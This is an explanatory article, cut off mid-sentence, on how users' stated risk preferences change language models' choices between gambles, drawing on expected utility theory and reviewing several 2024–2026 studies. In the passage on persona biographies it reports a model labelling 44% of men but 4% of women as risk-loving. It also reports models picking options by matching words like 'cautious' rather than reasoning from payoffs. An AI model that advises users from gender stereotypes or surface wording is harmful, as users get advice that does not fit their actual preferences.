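# How stated user preferences change language models' choices between gambles

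## What a stated preference should change in a choice between gambles

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice on decisions with uncertain results, such as where to put savings, and companies have begun to build versions that act on a user's behalf. Good advice on such decisions depends on the person as well as the odds, because two people who agree about every probability can still reasonably choose differently if one minds a bad result more than the other does. A user can tell the model her attitude to risk with a sentence such as "I am cautious" or "I like to take chances". This is called a stated preference, as opposed to a revealed preference, which an observer infers from choices the person has made.

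Researchers use gambles, usually over money, to study how stated preferences affect a model's choices. They hold the payoffs and probabilities fixed, replace the stated preference with its opposite (a preference switch) and record whether the choice changes. Many also record the default choice, which the model makes when the prompt doesn't mention preferences. A changed choice is hard to interpret by itself. If the user asks for caution, for example, the model may have worked out what caution implies for these payoffs, or it may have matched the word "cautious" to whichever option looks safe. In many problems both methods lead to the same choice, so researchers who want to tell them apart have to know beforehand which choice the preference implies.

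### Expected value and expected utility

A gamble, or lottery, is an option whose possible payoffs and their probabilities the chooser knows. Consider a user who must pick one of these:

- A: $500 for certain.
- B: a 50% chance of $1,100, and otherwise nothing.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For B that is 0.5 × $1,100 + 0.5 × $0 = $550, compared with $500 for A. A risk-neutral user cares only about expected value, so she should take B.

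Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, makes room for people who care about more than the average. It replaces each sum of money with its utility, a number for how much that sum is worth to the person, and then averages in the same way:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each x is a payoff, p is its probability and u(x) is its utility. Suppose the user's utility is the square root of the payoff. Then A has a utility of √500, or 22.4, and B has an expected utility of half of √1,100, or 16.6, so she should take A. The square-root curve flattens as payoffs grow. The first $500 adds 22.4 to her utility, while the next $600 adds only 10.8.

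Utilities have no natural unit, so the gap between 22.4 and 16.6 is easier to understand in money. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble. For user B, this is 16.6 squared, or about $275, so she should accept any sure amount above that and refuse any below it. A cautious user should therefore sometimes choose the gamble, as B should if she is offered $250 instead of $500. A model that has merely associated caution with certainty will wrongly recommend the $250.

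The example leaves out everything else the user owns, which can change the right choice. Strictly, a monetary outcome is a person's total fortune (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). If the same user already has $10,000, her utility with A is √10,500, or 102.47, and her expected utility with B is the average of √11,100 and √10,000, or 102.68. She should now choose B. The better choice switches from A to B when her other money reaches about $1,012. The lottery questions in Wang, Li and Chen's *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) are typical in giving only prizes and probabilities, and the utilities they fit to the answers depend only on the prizes. This works as long as nobody mentions wealth. A model that recommends B to a mildly cautious user with savings has not necessarily made a mistake.

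Risk attitude is how much expected value a person will give up to avoid risk (risk-averse) or to take it (risk-seeking). The square-root user is risk-averse because her certainty equivalent for a gamble worth $550 on average is only $275. A risk-seeking user's certainty equivalent is higher than the expected value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the idea with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. Because they have the same values and beliefs, an assistant given only that information could not make the right choice for both of them.

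Textbook expected utility theory has to represent Kate's caution in her utilities, perhaps by counting the stress of uncertainty as part of the evening. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitude separate from the value of outcomes. Some theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, make this separation formally and allow risk attitudes that expected utility does not. For example, if a person values every dollar equally but squares the probability of getting the better payoff, a 50% chance counts as 25%, and B is again worth $275 to her.

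### Dominance

A third option, C, offers a 50% chance of $1,200 and otherwise nothing. One gamble dominates another if everyone who prefers more money to less should choose it over the other, whatever their risk attitude. C dominates B. If the same coin decides both, C pays $100 more than B on heads and the same on tails. If separate coins decide them, B will sometimes pay when C does not, but C still offers at least as good a chance as B of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching sums above $1,100 and up to $1,200. Economists call this weaker relation stochastic dominance.

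No stated preference for caution or boldness can justify choosing B over C, because C dominates B. The risk-neutral user values C at $600 and B at $550, and the square-root user's expected utility is 17.3 for C and 16.6 for B. Dominance doesn't determine how either gamble compares with A, the sure $500, which the square-root user prefers to both.

### Where the choice should switch

Economists often describe risk attitude with a single number. In the family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the utility of a positive payoff x is

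u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), for r other than 1.

A higher r means more aversion to risk. With r = 0 the formula gives expected value, with r = 0.5 it gives twice the square root (which ranks gambles exactly as the square root does), and a negative r describes a risk-seeker. The switch from B to A comes at the r for which the two options are worth the same. The divisor 1−r appears on both sides and cancels:

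500^(1−r) = 0.5 × 1,100^(1−r)

(1,100 / 500)^(1−r) = 2

1 − r = ln 2 / ln 2.2 = 0.693 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88

So r is about 0.12. Users with a lower r should take B, and those with a higher r should take A. If the sure amount falls to $300, the ratio of the prizes rises from 2.2 to 3.67, and the r at which the better choice switches rises to about 0.47. In general, for a sure amount S against a chance p of a larger amount G, the better choice switches at r = 1 − ln(1/p) / ln(G/S).

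| r | B's certainty equivalent | Choice if the sure amount is $500 | Choice if the sure amount is $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $693 | gamble | gamble |
| 0 | $550 | gamble | gamble |
| 0.12 | about $500 | either | gamble |
| 0.3 | $409 | sure amount | gamble |
| 0.47 | about $300 | sure amount | either |
| 0.5 | $275 | sure amount | sure amount |
| 0.8 | $34 | sure amount | sure amount |

The table stops below r = 1 because at r = 1 (where the formula becomes the logarithm) and above, a payoff of zero has a utility of minus infinity. The user should then prefer one cent for certain to B. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026), a theoretical paper on noisy choice, therefore applies this family of utility functions only to payoffs above zero.

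The recommendation flips between r = 0.11 and r = 0.13, although the two users barely differ. A sudden switch is therefore an error only if it happens at the wrong value of r.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, many choices between a sure amount and a chance at a larger one. With no emotion in the prompt, its choices switched sharply where the expected values were equal, as a risk-neutral chooser's should. When the prompt had it simulate fear, it almost stopped gambling across the whole range tested. Some of those refusals make sense. Between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, an example from the paper's opening illustration, anyone whose risk aversion r is above about 0.23 should take the $5. But the refusals continued as the gambles improved, even under mild fear,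 although a mildly fearful person would accept a good enough gamble. Softer wording did not reliably reduce the effect.

A preference stated in ordinary words doesn't specify a value of r, so it is hard to say exactly where the switch should come. Experiments with people give a rough guide. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a list of ten pairs of gambles by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The safer gamble in each pair pays $2.00 or $1.60, the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. A risk-neutral participant takes the safer gamble four times and then switches to the riskier one, while a more risk-averse participant switches later. Everyone should have switched by the bottom row, where the choice is between $3.85 for certain and $2.00 for certain. Between 56% and 81% of Holt and Laury's participants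 were risk-averse, and the estimates of r centred on values from 0.3 to 0.5.

A user anywhere in that range should take $500 over B. At $300 the switching point falls within the range, so someone with r = 0.3 should gamble and someone with r = 0.5 should not. A model told only that the user is cautious therefore has a fairly clear answer in the $500 version but not in the $300 version. An experimenter who marks its answer to the $300 version right or wrong is assuming a value of r that the user never gave. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly suggest that designers sort users into broad classes by their stated willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of estimating a precise coefficient for each user.

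Randomness in the answers also complicates the measurement. A language model usually samples its text, so it can choose differently when asked the same question twice, and researchers commonly assume that it picks an option more often the larger that option's advantage in utility. *Risk Aversion Reversals* shows that constant relative risk aversion, combined with many models of noisy choice, implies reversals, in which a more risk-averse chooser is more likely to take the riskier option. In the example, the formula above gives A an advantage over B of 11.6 at r = 0.5 but only 7.9 at r = 0.7, because a higher r compresses the whole scale of utilities. If the frequency of choosing A depends on that advantage, the more cautious chooser takes A less often. The percentage of safe choices is therefore an unreliable measure of caution. The sure amount at which a model chooses each option half the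 time is usually a better one, because the two options then have equal utility on any scale.

### What the statement is about

"I need $1,000 by tomorrow" is a statement about outcomes. If any smaller amount would be useless to the user, she should take B, however much she dislikes risk, because B gives her a 50% chance of getting what she needs and A gives her none. If she needs $400, she should take A. Anxious wording is a poor guide to which option suits a user, because a desperate user and a timid one can sound alike but need opposite advice. One prompt from Wang and colleagues has the model imagine being a parent saving for a child's education and adds, "The money absolutely must be there in 15 years." They class the prompt as cautious, but it doesn't say how much money the parent needs. If the safe option could not provide enough, the risky one would be the responsible choice.

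A user who says "I am cautious" states an attitude to risk without saying what the money is for. Statements about risk and statements about the money's purpose can lead to the same choice but mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last but wants a guaranteed minimum, and would give that up only for the chance of a very valuable gain. If the prize rises from two cups to ten, the second drinker may well take the coin flip, while the first has no reason to. An adviser who knew only that both avoid gambles could then choose wrongly for one of them.

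Some stated preferences name, or nearly name, the option to choose, as in "give me the gamble". *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), which studies pairs of model agents that make risky decisions together, assigns one persona the line "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the bolder option." A model can comply by identifying the bolder option and picking it, without weighing payoffs against probabilities, so its choice is weak evidence that it can reason from a preference.

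The same experiment shows why a persona's exact text matters more than its label. Its "risk-averse" persona believes that the best choice is "the one with the highest average payoff" and intends to weigh gain and loss evenly, which describes risk neutrality. An agent that followed this text faithfully would choose B over A, and a reader who went by the label would count that as a failure. The preference-consistent choice is the one that the stated preference implies, given the payoffs and probabilities, and here the stated preference is the persona's text.

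### Whom the statement describes

A statement about preferences can describe the model, the user or other people. Wang and colleagues assign a preference to the model when they tell it to role-play as "a cautious, risk-averse investor". The model then acts a part, and the imagined payoffs go to the character. Another cautious prompt has the model advise "a very conservative client who cannot afford to lose money", so the preference is the client's. Their main results average over five phrasings, including these two, so we cannot tell from them whether a model chooses differently when it plays a cautious investor than when it advises a cautious client.

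In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), the stated preferences come from real users. Participants first choose between lotteries and then describe in their own words how they like to choose. The researchers give this description to an AI agent, which predicts the participants' choices or chooses for them. This is closest to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot for advice. Assuming the model ought to follow the user at all, it should use her description to work out which choice suits her, without giving special weight to the choice it would make by default.

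A report about what people in general prefer is less directly relevant to the decision. It may be evidence that an option has a merit the prompt leaves out, but the model can't infer from it how much risk this user accepts. Even if 60% of investors would take A, a risk-neutral user should take B.

### Four checks on a model's choices

A model should reject dominated options whatever preference the user states. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called dominance perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice, then showed how easily people violate it. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, the first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. That pair gives a 25%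 chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better whether they win or lose, since it gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles directly, everyone picked the better one. A model that rejects a dominated option when it sees both options side by side has therefore passed only the easy version of the check. Researchers have already observed a language model choosing a dominated project.

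A model should switch from recommending the gamble to recommending the sure amount at the point the user's stated preference implies. An experimenter can test this by keeping the statement fixed and varying the sure amount. A user who has described a square-root utility should choose B over a sure $250 but prefer a sure $300 or $500 to B, while a risk-neutral user should give up B only for more than $550. Reversing the stated preference should often leave the choice unchanged. At $250, the square-root user, the risk-neutral user and any risk-seeking user should all choose B, so a model that changes its recommendation there when "bold" is replaced with "cautious" is probably responding to the word.

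A statement about preferences should not change a model's choice between gambles if it is irrelevant to that choice. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as exactly equal in value. In one condition, the prompt reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would choose the larger amount, so these reports are no evidence that people favour Tenits. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or 10 of the other and a safe amount in a single currency. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B leaned toward the currency that people had supposedly chosen. In an earlier version of the experiment, people reportedly preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The paper points out that following the crowd in that version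 is not plainly irrational, because people who give up units to get Tenits may know something, but this defence does not apply when they choose 12 over 11. The study did not test preferences stated by the user, but the same error would affect how a model uses them, because a sentence that mentions a choice can change the model's own choice even when it reveals no preference.

Rewording should not change the choice either, a condition that Tversky and Kahneman call invariance. Their first example of its failure is a study of lung cancer treatments. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through it and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through it and 22 are alive after five years. When respondents read these figures as survival rates, 18% favoured radiation. When others read them as deaths, 44% did, and physicians were no less susceptible than patients.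 A language model's choice should stay the same when either the gambles or the user's preference is reworded. "A 50% chance of $1,100" and "a 50% chance of getting nothing, otherwise $1,100" should lead to the same answer, and so should "I dislike risk" and "I am averse to risk". The experimenter has to make sure that the two versions are equivalent. "I am cautious" and "I cannot afford to lose anything" are not equivalent, because the square-root user could sincerely say the first and still take B over $250, while a user who meant the second literally, and counted the forgone $250 as a loss, should refuse B.

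## Experiments that vary the instruction and keep the gamble fixed

To measure the effect of a stated preference, an experimenter first needs to know what the model chooses without one. These default choices differ a good deal between models and have shifted with new releases.

### Default choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. No prompt mentioned a preference. The researchers varied the order of the two gambles, whether they involved gains or losses, whether the model saw probabilities or a list of past payoffs, and whether it had to explain its choice. They compared each model's choices across these versions with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected value.

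The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose almost as the imaginary chooser did, with correlations from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. Their choices depended strongly on the order of the gambles and on whether the gambles were described by stated probabilities or by past payoffs, as many users would describe an investment. Neither group chose like the human participants, whose choices had a correlation of at most 0.42 with those of any leading model. Mathematical training seems to explain much of the split. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, but a version of it trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model.

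Ge and colleagues call the reasoning models more rational, meaning closer to risk neutrality. But giving up some expected value to avoid risk is not irrational, while changing a choice because the options swapped places probably is. The two groups may also differ less in their attitude to risk than the correlations suggest. When the researchers fitted a curve to the choices with stated probabilities, the parameter for risk attitude (where 1 means risk-neutral) was 0.87 for GPT-5.1, 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.87 for the people. The main difference was that the reasoning models followed their curve more consistently. These estimates are fragile, since another version of the same formula gave 0.04 for the people.

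Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured the certainty equivalents of newer models. In the basic task, the model chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. The tokens have no value outside the game. A model that accepts a sure 10 but refuses a sure 9 has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral here. The measured certainty equivalents were 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

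The newer OpenAI models also gave steadier answers when the researchers changed the format or swapped the options. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect a common cause: newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose accordingly, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. In support of this, the older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) starts from the more ambitious hypothesis that models acquire stable risk "personalities" from their training. If Mikaelson and colleagues are right, we can't infer a personality from a steady risk-neutral default, because calculating expected values would also produce one.

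Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. It also moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but a larger number on this measure means less stability.)

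Risk neutrality over tokens did not extend to large sums of money. In another task, the researchers offered a gamble with equal chances of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times an average amount, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value at $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Under constant relative risk aversion, this percentage would stay the same, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the choice unchanged. To fit Opus 5's choices, the risk-aversion coefficient r would have to rise from about 0.4 to about 1.1. The default risk aversion that a preference statement has to change therefore depends on the size of the payoffs.

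One instruction tells the model to choose for a human by estimating what that person would want, without stating a preference. This is the benchmark's closest match to a user's situation. Five of the nine models chose differently for a human than for themselves, and all five were more cautious for the human. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 and Opus 5's from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50.

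For an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, a certainty equivalent of 7.76 corresponds to an r of about 0.27. Holt and Laury's typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to certainty equivalents between 7.4 and 5. Even the models that allow for human caution therefore allow for slightly less than people typically show in experiments, so a user who dislikes risk has reason to say so.

### A risk questionnaire with cautious and aggressive prompts

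Wang and colleagues gave six small open models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure people's risk tolerance. Four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A base model has only learned to predict text, and instruction tuning is a kind of post-training, the further training developers use to make a model follow instructions or behave in a chosen way. The other two were a Qwen model for mathematics and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All six date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much older and smaller than the leading models in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark.

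Each questionnaire answer has a score that the model doesn't see, and a higher total means more willingness to take risks. A total of 33 or more counts as high, and 18 or less counts as low. The models answered under neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, with five phrasings of each and 20 runs per phrasing. Most of the cautious and aggressive prompts assign the preference to the model by having it play a character, such as a retiree or a start-up founder.

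| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Aggressive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 9.9 |

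Every model's choices moved in the expected direction. Instruction tuning made Llama almost three times as responsive to the instructions, which is unsurprising because it trains a model to follow them.

A larger response to the instruction is not necessarily better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's cautious average was 14.7 and the lowest possible total is 13, so the model gave the lowest-scoring answer to more than 11 of the 13 questions on average. One of the questions shows why this is too uniform. It offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, scored 1 to 4 in that order. The expected values are $1,000, $2,500, $2,500 and $5,000, so the lowest-scoring answer also has the lowest expected value.

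With constant relative risk aversion, the cash is the best choice only for someone whose r is above about 0.57. Between 0.23 and 0.57, which includes the typical range for Holt and Laury's participants, the best choice is the 50% chance of $5,000. Below 0.23, it is the 5% chance of $100,000. A model that takes the cash whenever the prompt mentions caution therefore chooses wrongly for many cautious people. The highest score also doesn't distinguish risk-neutral people from risk-seekers, because both should earn it. No one with constant relative risk aversion should pick the 25% chance of $10,000, although it scores higher than the 50% chance of $5,000.

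The models also could not work out an answer in writing, because the prompts required a single letter. A model could get the same totals if it ranked the answers by how risky they sound and chose from one end of the list. Wang and colleagues note that reasoning models sometimes gave separate recommendations for different circumstances instead of one answer. Such advice can be best for a user who has said only that she is cautious, but the experiment could not give credit for it.

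Wang and colleagues describe the models as risk-neutral under neutral prompts, but the questionnaire's label for these scores is "average". That means average among people, most of whom are risk-averse, so the scores may not indicate risk neutrality.

### Matching a specified utility function

For a more exact measurement, Wang and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of lotteries with explicit payoffs and probabilities. In one set, the two lotteries in each pair have the same expected value but differ in how widely the payoffs spread, so a model that consistently picks the wider spread acts as if it prefers risk.

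To fit a utility function to a model's choices, the researchers assume that it picks the riskier lottery R over the safer lottery S with probability

P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(R) − EU(S)]))

Here β measures how strongly a difference in expected utility affects the choice. The model chooses at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the option with higher expected utility when β is very large. The researchers estimate β together with the shape of the utility function, for example r, and then check how many of the model's other choices these estimates predict.

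The best utility function predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60% for the model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. Random guessing would get about 50% right, so a single number for risk aversion would mean very little for the DeepSeek imitation. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted a fitted utility function without checking whether it described the model's behaviour.

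Even a good fit is easy to misread. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, constant relative risk aversion predicted only 56% of choices, while the Epstein–Zin formula, which economists designed for decisions over time, predicted 94%. For single lotteries, the two formulas rank options in the same order if they use the same coefficient, but Epstein–Zin in effect compares certainty equivalents, while the other compares utilities. At the fitted coefficient of about 3.5, the utilities of payoffs in the hundreds of dollars differ by a few millionths or less, which hardly affects the probability above unless β is very large, and the fitting procedure favoured small values. The gap in accuracy therefore probably comes from how the two formulas treat noise, which also produces risk aversion reversals. A coefficient of 3.5 would also make this model far more cautious than most people, although the questionnaire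 had placed it in the average band.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the procedure, starting from a utility function. They used it to label which lottery in each pair a model should choose, and tried to make the models' choices match the labels. The six target functions included constant relative risk aversion with r = 1, r = 0.71 and r = −5, the last of which is strongly risk-seeking.

The researchers first included up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt and told the model to follow the risk attitude they showed. Adding examples did not improve its choices on new pairs. They then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce the labelled choice, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour that choice over the alternative. With r = 1 as the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 83% of new labels after supervised fine-tuning and 92% after DPO. The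 true utility function would match 94%, because the labels contain some deliberate noise. DPO was better for most models and targets. When the researchers offered four lotteries instead of two, the DPO-trained model matched 78%, compared with 86% for the true function.

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training changes risk preferences more reliably than prompting does, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The prompt with examples tests whether a model can infer a preference from example choices, rather than follow one stated in words. The cautious and aggressive prompts do state a preference, but the researchers report their effect on the questionnaire, which has no target utility function. Telling the model "I value money by its square root" might work better or worse than giving it 40 examples.

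Training changed the models' questionnaire scores much less than prompting did. DPO with r = −5 as the target raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score under neutral prompts from 25.6 to 28.9, whereas the aggressive prompts raised it to 42.2. DPO with r = 1 lowered the score to 24.9, whereas the cautious prompts lowered it to 14.7. The shifts from training look too small, because on the question about cash and long shots, someone with r = −5 should take the 5% chance of $100,000 and someone with r = 1 should take the cash. The training seems to have taught the models to choose between lotteries in a particular format without giving them a general attitude to risk. The prompts changed answers across the questionnaire, but there is no evidence that the changes were the right size.

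Newer work suggests that training can generalise further. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instilled risk aversion in Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters by training them to have a described character. The risk aversion carried over to settings unlike those in training, and the amount of training text mattered far more than any other choice the researchers tested. They leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

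Post-training for other purposes can also change a model's default. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. The added caution persisted when prompts pushed against it. If an experiment uses only a cautious user and the model recommends the safe option, the cause may therefore be the model's training rather than the user's statement. The experimenter also needs to test the model with no stated preference and with the opposite preference.

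Prompts are particularly imprecise at setting the degree of risk aversion. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was risk-neutral by default, and that personality prompts changed its risk-taking but were limited as a way to produce a specific behaviour. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that models' choices jumped abruptly when prompts requested risk aversion in small increments, even with the much newer GPT-5.5.

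### Personas and inferred attitudes

A user may describe herself without mentioning risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave models short biographies of 400 invented people and left the models to infer each person's attitude to risk. One biography describes a software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading. Half the people were men and half were women, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 60. The models were Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, two small open models from 2024.

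The researchers first asked Llama whether each person loved risk, was neutral or avoided it. Llama called 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. In the next task, it played the role of each person and divided $10 between a stock fund and Treasury notes. It put an average of $6.33 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women. In the last task, it compared gambles with a series of sure amounts. One gamble paid $200 with a 30% chance and otherwise $100, and the sure amounts ran from $200 down to $100. The researchers used the answers to estimate a utility exponent. A value above 1 means risk-seeking over gains, and the estimates were 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women.

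The model attached very different risk labels to men and women, but the labels did not affect its choices between gambles. It may have learned which descriptions go with which labels without being able to work out what a label implies for a choice. The sure-amount task may also have been too hard for models of this size, whatever the persona. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, and larger models might behave differently.

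Liu and colleagues treat the labels as a success because studies of people also find that women are more risk-averse on average. But Llama classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, and an average difference between groups doesn't justify near-certainty about an individual. A model that advised real users this way would rely on a gender stereotype when they hadn't stated a preference.

In the preprint, the researchers used these labels as training targets to improve the models. For a person labelled risk-seeking, DPO trained the model to favour a sentence such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" over a cautious one. This teaches the model what a risk-seeking person would say, which is different from what she should choose. The published version, under the same title (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), reports a limited benefit: DPO can improve the models' economic rationality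 in the parameters related to losses. It also introduces the Risk Disparity Score to help assess whether a model's responses show the attitude to risk that suits the persona. Any such score depends on the researchers' judgment of the right attitude, which a biography seldom determines.

In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measure how easily a model's risk aversion can be changed, which they call manipulability. They compare models with people on gender-specific attitudes, uncertainty and decisions in assigned roles, so the preferences belong to a role or group rather than an actual user. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, both from early 2025, resembled people in some respects but differed notably in others.

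Mazyaki and colleagues value responsiveness because a responsive assistant can represent the person it serves. That is true up to a point, since a model that never changes its choice can't serve two people with different attitudes to risk. But a model also scores higher on responsiveness if it switches when the right choice is the same, as it is for most users choosing between a 50% chance of $1,100 and a sure $250.

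### Three levels of risk tolerance

Most of these experiments test only cautious and bold preferences. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) also tested one in between. They invented three people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and asked GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) to choose insurance plans as each person would. A bold person would typically choose a plan with a low premium and a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to contribute.

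The 1,000 test questions each offered four options and some background, such as family and medical history. The researchers derived the correct answers from a neural network's estimates rather than from real choices. They trained the network on a dataset that labelled the options for four types of decision-maker, to estimate the risk tolerance each option would suit.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer 89.5% of the time and GPT-4 89.2%, about the same as an older kind of program that looks up similar past cases. Both language models were nearly perfect for the people with tolerances of 0 and 1 but weaker for the person at 0.5. Because the overall figure averages the three, this implies roughly 70% to 80% for the person at 0.5. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also describe the extremes. The older program, which receives the tolerance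 as a number, did better for that person.

These scores combine ten answers per question. The model answered five times with a prompt for the person in question and five times with prompts for the other two people, and the researchers subtracted the second set of votes from the first. This helps when the three people should choose different plans, as they generally should in this dataset, but it would fail if one plan suited all three. That plan would get five votes for and five against, leaving it level with plans that received no votes. If one of the five favourable votes went to another plan by chance, the other plan would win by 1 to −1. The procedure therefore favours choosing different plans for different people even where the right choice stays the same. An ordinary user asks only once and so doesn't benefit from this voting.

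GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-5, which Mainali and colleagues suggest may mean the task doesn't require complex reasoning. The questions describe the plans' costs but not the chance of needing treatment, so a model can't compare the plans as gambles with known odds. It can still score well at the extremes by matching low risk tolerance with the most protective plan and high risk tolerance with the cheapest premium. That method doesn't show which plan suits someone with moderate tolerance.

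## Tests of whether the choice follows from the preference

A model can score well on the insurance questions just by matching words, so testing whether it does more requires separating the wording of a preference from what the preference implies. Experimenters can mention choices that reveal no preference and see whether the model follows them anyway. They can also change the gamble, or the way they ask about it, and see whether the answers still fit a single preference. Most such experiments attribute preferences to other people or state none, so they provide better evidence about how models reason than about how models treat a user's own wishes.

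### Preferences between two currencies

In their first study with the two equal currencies (Tenits and Tanas), Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, 109 to 111 and 407 to 413. In half the sessions they swapped the currency names, so that the stated preference was for Tanas. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B each answered 100 times per version, with no memory between sessions, and the researchers counted each session as a separate agent.

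Every agent made six choices between the lottery and a sure payment. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. The sure payment was 10, 8 or 5 units, and each amount was offered once in Tenits and once in Tanas. An agent that accepts a sure 10 Tenits but turns down a sure 10 Tanas favours Tenits.

When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of agents took it in the currency that people preferred but not in the other one. When it was 5, which halved the expected value, 17.0% still did. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy people's preferences less when doing so lowers the expected value, but still copy them to some extent.

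The first percentage is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because at 10 units every option is worth the same and an agent loses nothing by letting other people's taste break the tie.

The second is harder to excuse. If the currencies are equal, the lottery carries no risk, because it pays 10 units whichever currency comes up. A sure 5 is worse for everyone, however cautious. It hardly helps to suppose that people know of some hidden advantage. If a Tenit is really worth t Tanas, a risk-neutral chooser should take a sure 8 Tenits only when

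8t > 5t + 5

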